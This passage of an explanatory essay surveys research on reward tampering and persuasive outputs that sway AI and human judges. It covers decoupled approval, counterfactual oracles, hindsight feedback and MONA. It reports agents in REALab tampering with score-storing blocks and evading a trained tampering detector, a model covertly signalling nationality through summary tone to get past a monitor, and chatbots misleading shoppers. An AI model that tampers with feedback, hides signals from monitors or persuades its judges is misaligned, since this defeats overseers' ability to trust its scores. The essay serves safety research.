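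The auditor should justify only one of the two responses at a time, show each pair in both orders, and repeat identical prompts to measure noise. The auditor should also ask the judge the factual question separately, before and after it reads the responses.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The judge knows the law beforehand, but states it wrongly and prefers the wrong advice after reading a false justification | The response's claim became a premise |
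| The judge's view of the law stays the same, but a sentence about harm changes its verdict | The response changed how the judge read the principle |
| The judge has the law wrong beforehand and prefers the wrong advice without any justification | The judge already shared the writer's mistake |
| Only the stated author changes, and so does the verdict | Self-preference |

To test the critique step, the auditor can give the judge one response at a time and count the critiques that repeat the response's false claim as fact. Rerunning the whole test with a judge from an unrelated model family would show how much of the problem comes from self-evaluation and how much affects any AI judge.

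## Decoupling the scored action from the action taken

Debate, critics and written principles all let the judge read an output before scoring it, then try to limit how much the output distorts the score. Decoupling is more radical because the developer arranges the feedback so that an output cannot influence its own score. The idea comes mostly from research on reward tampering. The strongest results for decoupling concern agents that interfere with a sensor or a stored score, and they apply only partly to a judge whom the output has persuaded.

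### Feedback from a different place

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a household robot that finds it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The sensor then reports the maximum reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns how good a state is only while it is in that state, so all its evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has broken. Everitt and colleagues call such a state "self-aggrandising". They prove that if rewards could be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

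With decoupled feedback, the robot can learn about one state while it is in another. It might hear how good the shower is while standing in the kitchen, where the sensor works. If at most q states produce false reports and the robot can collect reports about the shower from more than 2q states, most of the reports must be true, so a majority vote gives the true reward. For example, if two states produce false reports, reports from five states are enough.

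The proof assumes that errors depend on where the robot is, not on what the report is about. That is reasonable for a sensor that gives wrong readings when wet, but a persuasive answer can mislead people wherever they read it. Five raters who read the same invented statistic may all believe it, and a majority vote would then confirm the error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that modelling human misjudgement probably requires different assumptions.

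### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the reader from the scoring. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against what actually happened. When there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

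If F is the quantity in question and o is the answer, the reward after an erasure could be −(F − o)². An oracle maximises this by giving the average value of F that it expects if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on published predictions. When a prediction was published, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned without one, plus 60% of the predicted profit. If it would have earned 6 and the oracle published a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. After training, the oracle, a small neural network, predicted profits perfectly when its answers stayed hidden, but its published predictions were wrong. An oracle rewarded for published predictions could have answered 10.5, because publishing that number would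 have made the profit 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows why this works by drawing two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world where people do. In a later variant, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning.

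This is full decoupling, since no judge's beliefs enter the score. A developer could train a shopping assistant this way by checking its claims against the product table in conversations that no customer sees. But something other than a reader must be able to establish the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Developers often rely on human raters because no such check is available.

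### Taking one action and asking about another

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action that a human overseer would rate highest. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

They start from an agent that describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. The action cannot affect its own score, because it has not happened yet. Waiting for a person at every step would be impractical, so decoupled approval achieves something similar by drawing two actions at random:

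1. In state s, the policy draws an action a, and the agent carries it out.
2. The policy independently draws another action k, called the query, using the same probabilities.
3. The supervisor scores how good it would be to take k in state s. This approval is written δ(s, k). The score that reaches the agent may differ from it, because a may have interfered with the feedback.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to the score received. It does not use the score to change the probability of a, unless the two draws happen to be the same action.

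The supervisor's approval is supposed to account for long-term consequences already. Training can therefore be myopic, meaning it favours the action with the highest approval now and does not add up later rewards.

### Why a uniform error cancels out

Suppose the action taken leads to a new state s′, which adds an amount c(s′) to any score the supervisor gives. For example, the agent may have pressed a button that adds one point. Write π(k|s) for the probability that the policy draws k, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The average training update is then proportional to

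E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k|s)].

The error c(s′) depends on a, which the policy drew independently of k. The part of the update that contains the error therefore splits into two factors:

E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k|s)].

The second factor is always zero:

Σ π(k|s) · ∇ log π(k|s) = Σ ∇π(k|s) = ∇ Σ π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0, summed over every k.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so training cannot make every action more likely at once. Adding the same amount to every score therefore does not change the average update, and only the approval δ(s, k) remains. In ordinary training the query is the action taken, so the two factors do not separate, and training favours actions that increase the error.

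Suppose an agent can work, which has an approval of 0.6, or tamper, which has an approval of 0.1 but adds 1 to the next score. It currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, working scores 0.6 and tampering scores 1.1, so tampering becomes more common. In decoupled training, the scored action is chosen independently of the action taken, so half of the scores for each action include the extra point. Working then scores 1.1 on average and tampering 0.6, which preserves the true difference of 0.5.

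The error cancels only on average, so it can still make individual updates noisier. The cancellation also requires the error to be the same for every query, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings.

### The experiment with movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically interfere with its feedback. The distance between two blocks stores each score, and the agent can change it by pushing or throwing the blocks. In Uesato and colleagues' main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the score received ever differs from the true one by more than 10.

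The supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards. It made no attempt to penalise tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
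| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

*Results from Uesato and colleagues. Q-learning estimates a value for each action, while policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly.*

Most of the drop in tampering from 78% came from replacing rewards with myopic approval, which gives the agent no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Agents with ordinary approval still tampered when the blocks lay on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so the remaining cases may have been accidental.

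These figures average only two training runs with different random seeds, or three for standard training. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except under standard training, where they varied by 20. The difference between 18% and 6% is therefore larger than the observed variation, although two runs are too few to estimate that variation precisely. Most of the agents also trained for about 100 million steps with a simulated supervisor, which gave far more feedback than people could.

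A filter that catches manipulative outputs from a finished model may miss them when a model is trained against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering. They penalised the agent for suspected tampering and ended the episode when the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

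### When the query itself is persuasive

Kumar and colleagues also intend the blocks to represent people. In their example of a personal assistant, feedback is corrupt if the user's mental state or biased information makes it differ from their idealised preferences. This definition covers misleading belief shifts, but the proof covers only influences that change every score by the same amount. Putting the user in a generous mood might have that effect, but persuading them of a false claim would mainly raise the scores of answers that rely on it.

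The effect of a persuasive query can be written as an extra term b(k), the amount by which reading k raises the score for k. The score is now δ(s, k) + c(s′) + b(k). The independent draws still remove c, but b depends on the query, just as the approval does. The average update is therefore

∇E[δ(s, k) + b(k)],

with the average taken over queries. Training maximises quality plus sway.

Suppose an honest answer deserves a score of 0.6 and doesn't sway the judge. A slick answer deserves only 0.4, but reading it leads the judge to add 0.3. The judge gives the slick answer 0.7 and the honest one 0.6, so training favours the slick answer even though the policy drew the query independently. This happens whenever the slick answer's advantage in sway is greater than its disadvantage in quality. If both answers swayed the judge equally, the effect would cancel out.

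Uesato and colleagues recognise this gap in the proof but leave the problem open. They call an action self-aggrandizing if it can raise the feedback for queries about itself. They suspect, but have not proved, that training would still usually move in the right direction if the policy rarely chose such actions.

Whether rarity helps depends on how the action influences its score. Suppose an agent can send its supervisor a misleading report, and the query names this action without including the report. The report sways the supervisor only if the agent has actually sent it. If the policy sends it with probability p, a query about sending it receives the extra 0.3 only a fraction p of the time. Its average score is 0.4 + 0.3p, which is higher than 0.6 only when p is above two thirds, so training makes the action rarer if it starts out rare.

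A persuasive answer is different because the judge has to read it to score it. Whenever such an answer is the query, the judge is exposed to it, even if the policy rarely produces it.

| What raises the score by 0.3 | Honest and slick scores, slick option drawn 10% of the time | Honest and slick scores, slick option drawn 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the slick action raises every score | 0.63 and 0.43 | 0.87 and 0.67 |
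| Taking the slick action raises only its own score | 0.60 and 0.43 | 0.60 and 0.67 |
| Reading the slick answer raises its score | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.60 and 0.70 |

*Average scores under decoupled approval, calculated for an honest option worth 0.6 and a slick one worth 0.4.*

The problem in the last row can still take longer to appear if the answer is rare, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy has not produced. Once the policy produces it, each update makes it more common on average.

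When raters score single answers in RLHF, the only thing that happens is that the rater reads the text, so there is no separate action to decouple. Drawing a second answer and scoring that one instead would sway the rater just as much. Decoupled approval is more useful for agents that act between ratings, or assistants that talk to the same user for weeks, because their earlier actions can affect later scores.

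An auditor can test for the two effects separately. To look for a uniform change, the auditor asks the judge to score a fixed set of unrelated outputs before and after the judge interacts with the policy. If all the scores rise by about the same amount, decoupling should help. To measure sway, the auditor compares the judge's scores for the same answer with and without its explanation, as in the JUPE benchmark. Decoupling will not correct any difference between those scores.

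Decoupling can also make the judge's task harder. Uesato and colleagues point out that a supervisor who scores an action that nobody takes has to imagine its consequences. If the supervisor relies on the agent's description of those consequences, the description can mislead it even more easily.

### Fixing the standard in advance

Other proposals let the judge see the output but try to stop the output from changing the judge's standard. One is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent using it evaluates possible futures with its current reward function, even if its actions would change that function later, so it earns no extra reward directly from changing the function.

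A small example with rocks and diamonds shows that the details matter. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also alter the function.

- A standard agent changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both.
- An agent that plans with its current function, and expects any correction to change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
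- An agent that plans with its current function, but ignores the effect of corrections on its later behaviour, neither avoids the user nor alters the function. It ends up collecting diamonds.

The last result assumes that the reward function depends only on the state of the world and does not affect the world. Even when this assumption holds, the method protects only future versions of the reward function. A reward model that has learned from misled raters already contains their errors, and freezing it, as RLHF usually does, preserves them.

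A different approach lets the reward function change, but only in response to facts outside the agent's control. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls such a learning process uninfluenceable. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and banking is the easier way for the child to earn rewards. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls this process riggable, because the agent's behaviour changes which reward function it should expect to learn.

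They also define a weaker condition, unriggability, under which the agent cannot change the reward function it should expect on average but can still manipulate the reward in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. White and black are still equally likely to be the side that must win, so the average reward function stays the same. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

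In the simulations, a riggable agent sometimes avoided learning which career was right. When both parents would have said "doctor", it went straight for the banker's money without asking them. It valued this at 4.9 because it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, but the true value was −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any process for learning a reward function uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must follow whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one itself. But if it must follow what someone would have written had it never been switched on, what it writes has no effect on the reward function it must follow. Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe a similar agent, which predicts what its reward function would have become under a fixed, safe policy. Such an agent may ignore a real correction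 that the user would not have made under that policy.

A judge can use a simple version of the envelope by writing down its own answer before it sees the one it will score. A similar step helped the judge in Zhou's experiments, but this method only works for questions the judge can already answer. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A developer who wants to correct the judge during training must therefore give up some of the protection.

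### Should a judge's standards be frozen?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that holding a person's initial standards fixed can also do harm. In their model, an AI system can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the person can evaluate the same action differently in each state.

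In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He does not want this at first, but would approve once it had happened. If the system maximises Bob's approval at each moment, influencing him loses 100 points at first and gains 100 at every later step, so it increases the total score over three or more steps. Scoring by Bob's initial standards prevents this if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his standards, it will try to keep him one and will steer him back if he changes his mind. Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may repeat the views that the system has preserved.

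Fixed standards can also lead a system to change people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy it makes him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, while others are so cautious that they often permit only inaction. One of the cautious objectives allows only policies that the person would prefer to inaction in every state they could reach, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction. Myopic training, which shortens the system's planning horizon, is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, since clickbait can earn reward in a single step.

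The objection is strongest for values, where it may be unclear whether Bob's earlier or later self should decide. Factual questions have an answer that does not depend on the judge, but freezing the judge's beliefs can still produce wrong scores. If the television shopper kept an initial doubt about the 8K resolution, that would protect against a false claim but also penalise a true one. To score both correctly, the shopper needs to learn the resolution from something other than the assistant's reply, such as a specification sheet or, with hindsight feedback, the television itself.

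## Changing what the judge knows when it scores

Hindsight feedback trains an AI on ratings that the judge gives only after seeing what an output led to, in reality or in a simulation. For example, a shopper who rates an assistant after the television arrives can check the resolution instead of relying on what the assistant said. A developer can also withhold the AI's explanation from the judge, ask for the judge's own answer first, or supply outside evidence. Each remedy blocks one way an output can raise its own score but leaves others open.

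### Foresight and hindsight value

Advice mostly matters through what people do with it. Write a(y) for the action a user takes after reading output y, and U(a, w) for how good that action is if the facts are w. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects what Liang and colleagues call the foresight value:

F(y) = Σ q(w) · U(a(y), w), summed over every w.

As before, q is the judge's belief after reading y. The hindsight value replaces q with m, the probabilities given by a world model (a model that predicts what will happen):

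H(y) = Σ m(w) · U(a(y), w).

The world model never receives the conversation as input. If the world model is a language model, the developer leaves the conversation out of its prompt. The output therefore affects q but not m. The output still affects the score through a(y), as it should, because good advice changes what people do.

In the earlier television example, the assistant's claim that the set has 8K resolution gave the purchase a foresight value of 0.8. If the world model has the product table and the set is only 4K, the hindsight value is −1, so training discourages the false claim.

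A world model without the table does worse. If it gives every set a 30% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of the purchase is −0.4 whether or not the claim was true. Buying nothing is worth 0, so training would teach the assistant to talk shoppers out of buying, even when the set is what they need. Hiding the output from the world model stops false claims from being rewarded, but the world model then needs another source of facts.

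### Results in the marketplace

In the simulated marketplace, each shop offered three products of one kind, each with a price and eight features. The customer had one absolute requirement. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and also supplied the simulated outcomes. The customer compared conversations with chatbots in two shops and chose the service it preferred. These choices gave 10,000 comparisons for training. With immediate feedback, the customer chose before learning anything more about its purchase. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

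Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution. The one priced at $1,438 scores 1, and the one at $1,860 scores 0.77.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, ended with satisfaction of 0.97 and utility of −0.71, where satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility score, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have made one. Those customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, left utility somewhat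 higher, at −0.51. Partial hindsight raised utility to 0.18 under both methods, though satisfaction was lower, at 0.41 with the reward model and 0.35 without it.

These results depend on the AI customer rating as people do. To check this, the researchers showed ten of the scenarios to 30 people each. The AI's preference matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but a true match rate of 75% would still give that result about one time in 18. Majority votes also hide disagreement between individual raters.

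The main human study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
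| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

*Averages from Liang and colleagues' human study.*

The first row matters most to an auditor because it shows that people rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The study was large but narrow, since participants chose from a few set questions and read replies that the researchers had generated beforehand.

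### What hindsight misses

A judge can learn only from outcomes it sees. In one failure case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that the $950 one was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the outcome did not reveal that the chatbot's claim was false or that the customer had spent $180 more than necessary. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of buying a good product would also go uncorrected.

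The simulator used to predict outcomes can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that its errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. But training can still exploit an error it did not cause. Suppose the simulator treats any television with an unspecified resolution as 8K. If the chatbot recommended those sets, every simulated customer would be satisfied, but real customers would be disappointed.

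*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, every imperfect model is exploitable, except those that rank all policies correctly or treat them all as equal. The theorem does not show that training will find a wrong ranking or that the loss will be large.

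In the marketplace, replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model lowered utility only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. But a shopping outcome depends on one or two facts in a table. In the tenancy example, the policy and the simulator may both have learned the false rule that tenants can skip the last month's rent. The simulated landlord would then accept this, and the judge would see the bad advice succeed. A judge who had doubted the advice might drop those doubts, so hindsight would make the score less accurate.

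Simulating more than the judge needs can also do harm. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes two options that succeed 80% and 30% of the time. Each outcome also includes ten irrelevant yes-or-no details, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the better option and 90% for the worse one. A crude world model that fits a single rate to success and all ten details estimates the success rate at about 16% for the better option and 85% for the worse, so it always picks the wrong one. The same model picks correctly when it is fitted to success alone. The example is contrived, but it supports simulating only the facts that the score depends on.

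Long simulations are riskier still. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robots in a learned simulator, describes how early errors build up until the simulator shows successes that would not really happen, which training then rewards. Its remedy is to start some simulations close to the critical moment. However, a short simulation can miss consequences that take time, so developers have to weigh those omissions against the errors of a longer one. In Liang and colleagues' theory, each further step of hindsight shrinks the bound on what the judge is missing, but the proof does not cover errors in the simulated steps.

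Some harms develop too slowly for either approach to catch. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models and well-being, recounts a widely reported case in which a late-night speculative chat grew into an all-consuming story. The assistant kept encouraging the user for days while the user's sleep and eating got worse. A judge shown the result of one conversation would have missed most of this. Even short-term hindsight is unusual in practice, since current RLHF collects feedback during the interaction, according to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026).

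### Asking the judge to be careful

A much easier remedy is to warn the judge. Cai and colleagues tried this on ten of the judges in JUPE, the benchmark in which explanations made AI judges more lenient. They added a one-sentence warning to the prompt and showed the judges deliberately persuasive explanations.

| What the judge received | CRR | IRR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
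| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| "Be conservative" instruction | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Instruction to work out its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| Warning that the explanation may bias it | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| Instruction to summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

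*Average rejection rates for wrong answers (CRR) and right answers (IRR) from Cai and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those averages.*

Warnings and summaries had almost no effect. Telling the judges to be conservative reversed about a third of the shift towards leniency, and having them solve the question first reversed about a fifth. Neither made the judges noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both made the judges stricter, which reduced the explanation's effect on their verdicts, but the judges were no less likely to believe the explanation.

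Individual judges also differ widely from the averages. Two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction. One of them, Gemma 3-12B, rejected 48.5% of wrong answers with the instruction, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%. InternVL3.5-8B became slightly worse at rejecting wrong answers. A developer would have to test the instruction on the particular judge.

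Solving first had a weak effect in JUPE, whereas in Zhou's experiment, writing down its own answer made a judge reject nearly all wrong ones. The instructions may explain the difference. JUPE did not require its judges to produce an answer before the verdict, and merely telling Zhou's judge to recompute the answer had not worked either. JUPE's questions were also harder. On average, its 14 judges could answer only 52% of the main questions themselves.

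### Withholding the explanation

Hiding an AI's explanation from the judge prevents the explanation from swaying the score. In JUPE, this would undo the shift towards leniency, so judges would reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. Judges would still see the answer, which can sway a judge who has no opinion on the question.

A judge that sees only the final answer also can't check the reasoning, which matters in uses such as tutoring. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training that checks only the final answer with training on complete human solutions. The two produced similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% contained a reasoning error after answer-only training, compared with 11.4% after training on human solutions. One solution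 reached the correct answer, that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

The same experiments suggest a compromise. The researchers labelled solutions only by whether the final answer matched the reference, so no explanation could influence the labels. They then trained a reward model that took the whole solution as input and predicted those labels. Training a policy against this model, instead of against the final answers, cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. Apparently the reward model had learned to recognise bad steps, although nobody had labelled any. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other subjects, the reward model might learn to favour whatever style of explanation usually accompanies right answers.

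For many outputs, the reasoning can't be withheld from the judge. The steps of a proof are what the judge has to score, and legal advice without reasons is hard to assess or use.

### Recording an answer first

A judge can limit an explanation's influence by recording an answer before reading it. This also gives the auditor a direct record of how the judge's belief shifted, which is useful even if recording the answer has no other effect.

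A judge can record an answer and still change it later. People in the debate studies chose an answer before reading anything, and many who were right at first switched after questioning a single consultant. To have much effect, the procedure has to restrict later steps, for example by accepting only outputs that match the recorded answer, or by requiring the judge to name a piece of evidence it has checked before it can change its answer.

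In the strict version, the score depends only on what the judge believed before seeing the output, so the output can't change the beliefs used to score it. But the judge then rejects every right answer it could not have reached itself. This version suits questions the judge usually gets right, which are where a developer least needs the policy's help. Asking for checked evidence rejects fewer right answers, provided there is evidence to check.

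### Bringing in outside evidence

In JUPE, Cai and colleagues tested how much evidence helps by replacing the images with blank ones for 11 judges. Without explanations, the judges' rejection rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones when they could see the image, and 5.6 points higher when they could not. The image remained useful when explanations were present, but plain justifications still made the judges more lenient, lowering the rejection of wrong answers by about 17 points with the image and 23 points without it. Giving a judge the evidence is therefore not enough to prevent this leniency if the judge can reach a verdict without using it.

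Who selects the evidence also matters. For questions about everyday scenes, the researchers drew a red box around the object the answer named, whether or not the answer was right. The box contained nothing false, but adding it to a plain explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by a further 7.2 percentage points. A citation chosen by the policy could have a similar effect by directing the judge to a passage that looks supportive. An auditor should therefore have someone other than the policy choose the documents, or have the judge search without taking search terms from the output.

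A reference solution is stronger evidence because it covers every step. In the mathematics study, people saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Judging was still difficult. One model's rate of reasoning errors was 19.8%, but it fell to 7.9% when two raters had to agree on an error and rose to 31.7% when one was enough. Outside evidence makes the judge less dependent on the output for facts, but the judge must still interpret both the evidence and the output. The evidence also doesn't help the judge check claims it does not cover, and it cannot expose an answer that misleads by selecting true facts unless it includes the missing ones.

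### Scoring before or after the outcome

Outcomes are evidence too, but unlike a reference solution, they are something the policy may be able to change or make look different. Other researchers therefore recommend that the judge score each action before its outcome occurs, rather than in hindsight.

Process feedback changes what the judge knows by scoring the steps instead of the result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that talks to the same user repeatedly. If training rewards total satisfaction, the assistant can gain by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. But if the user scores each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it.

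Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA uses only the current step:

r₁ + A₁.

A₁ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Decoupled approval also relies on such judgements.

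In one experiment, a model prepared a summary of a loan application with the applicant's nationality removed, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality covertly through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant with $355 left over each year as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an otherwise identical English applicant as having an "extremely low margin". With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without using that information.

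The researchers then based approval on outcomes. A frozen copy of the decision-maker read the summary and made a loan decision, and the quality of that decision determined the approval. The hidden code returned because a slanted summary steered the frozen model towards the rewarded decision. This setup resembles hindsight simulation, in which a simulated user reads the output and acts on it, and the judge sees the outcome.

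Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its real consequences. But this is close to the foresight value that went wrong in the marketplace. They accept this drawback, acknowledging that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a human rater expect good results. They add that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer approves it makes this kind of reward hacking more likely. Their method still rewards a single persuasive answer, although it removes the reward for setting up a trick over several steps.

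Hindsight feedback, by contrast, gives no credit for a promise that the result contradicts, but it rewards any action that makes the result look good, including hiding a failure. Farquhar and colleagues think that approval in advance, combined with other defenses against persuasion, will be safer for systems more capable than people. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could usually detect and correct.

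The choice between hindsight and approval depends on whether the policy can affect the evidence of its own success. A shopping assistant cannot change a television's resolution after the sale, so hindsight is the better choice. An agent that installs software and writes the log that people later read can change the evidence, so approval should come first. Farquhar and colleagues also describe mixtures, in which an overseer can predict how useful an action will be, pay a prediction market to do so, or run a simulation. Each successive option makes approval better informed but restores more of the incentive to manipulate outcomes. Even a prediction market could fail in the loan task, since traders who noticed the hidden code would correctly predict a high reward.

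A developer can also use outcomes without training on them. The judge approves actions in advance, and an auditor later compares a sample of those approvals with what happened. The auditor could detect misleading shifts from a consistent gap, and the policy would get no reward for tampering with outcomes. If the developer then uses those outcomes to correct the judge, the policy can again gain from influencing them, though less directly.

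For some questions, the judge lacks the necessary knowledge, has no evidence to consult, and will not see a result in time. Leaving out uncertain cases helps only if the scorer is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In the mathematics study, skipping the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores cut wrong answers from 14.1% to 2.7%. A persuaded judge is confident, so the same filter would keep the answers that persuaded it.

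| Task | Remedy that fits best | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer with a known reference, such as a mathematics result | Score the answer without its explanation | Persuasive explanations | Right answers reached by wrong reasoning |
| Question the judge can usually answer | Record the judge's answer first, and require checked evidence for any change | False claims replacing what the judge knows | The judge's own mistakes |
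| Advice that depends on documents, such as tenancy law | Outside evidence that the policy did not choose | Claims that the documents contradict | Selected true facts, and gaps in the documents |
| Advice with quick, visible results, such as shopping | Hindsight feedback | Promises that the results contradict | Options the user never learns about, and advice not to act |
| Long reasoning that the judge must read | Feedback on each step with a reference solution, or an opponent if there is none | Faulty steps behind a right final answer | Faulty steps that still convince the judge |
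| Agent that can alter the records of its own results | Approval before outcomes | Rewards for tampering with later results | Plans that only sound good |
| Hard question with no evidence and no visible result | Leave it out of training | All influence on the score | The policy learns nothing from the question |
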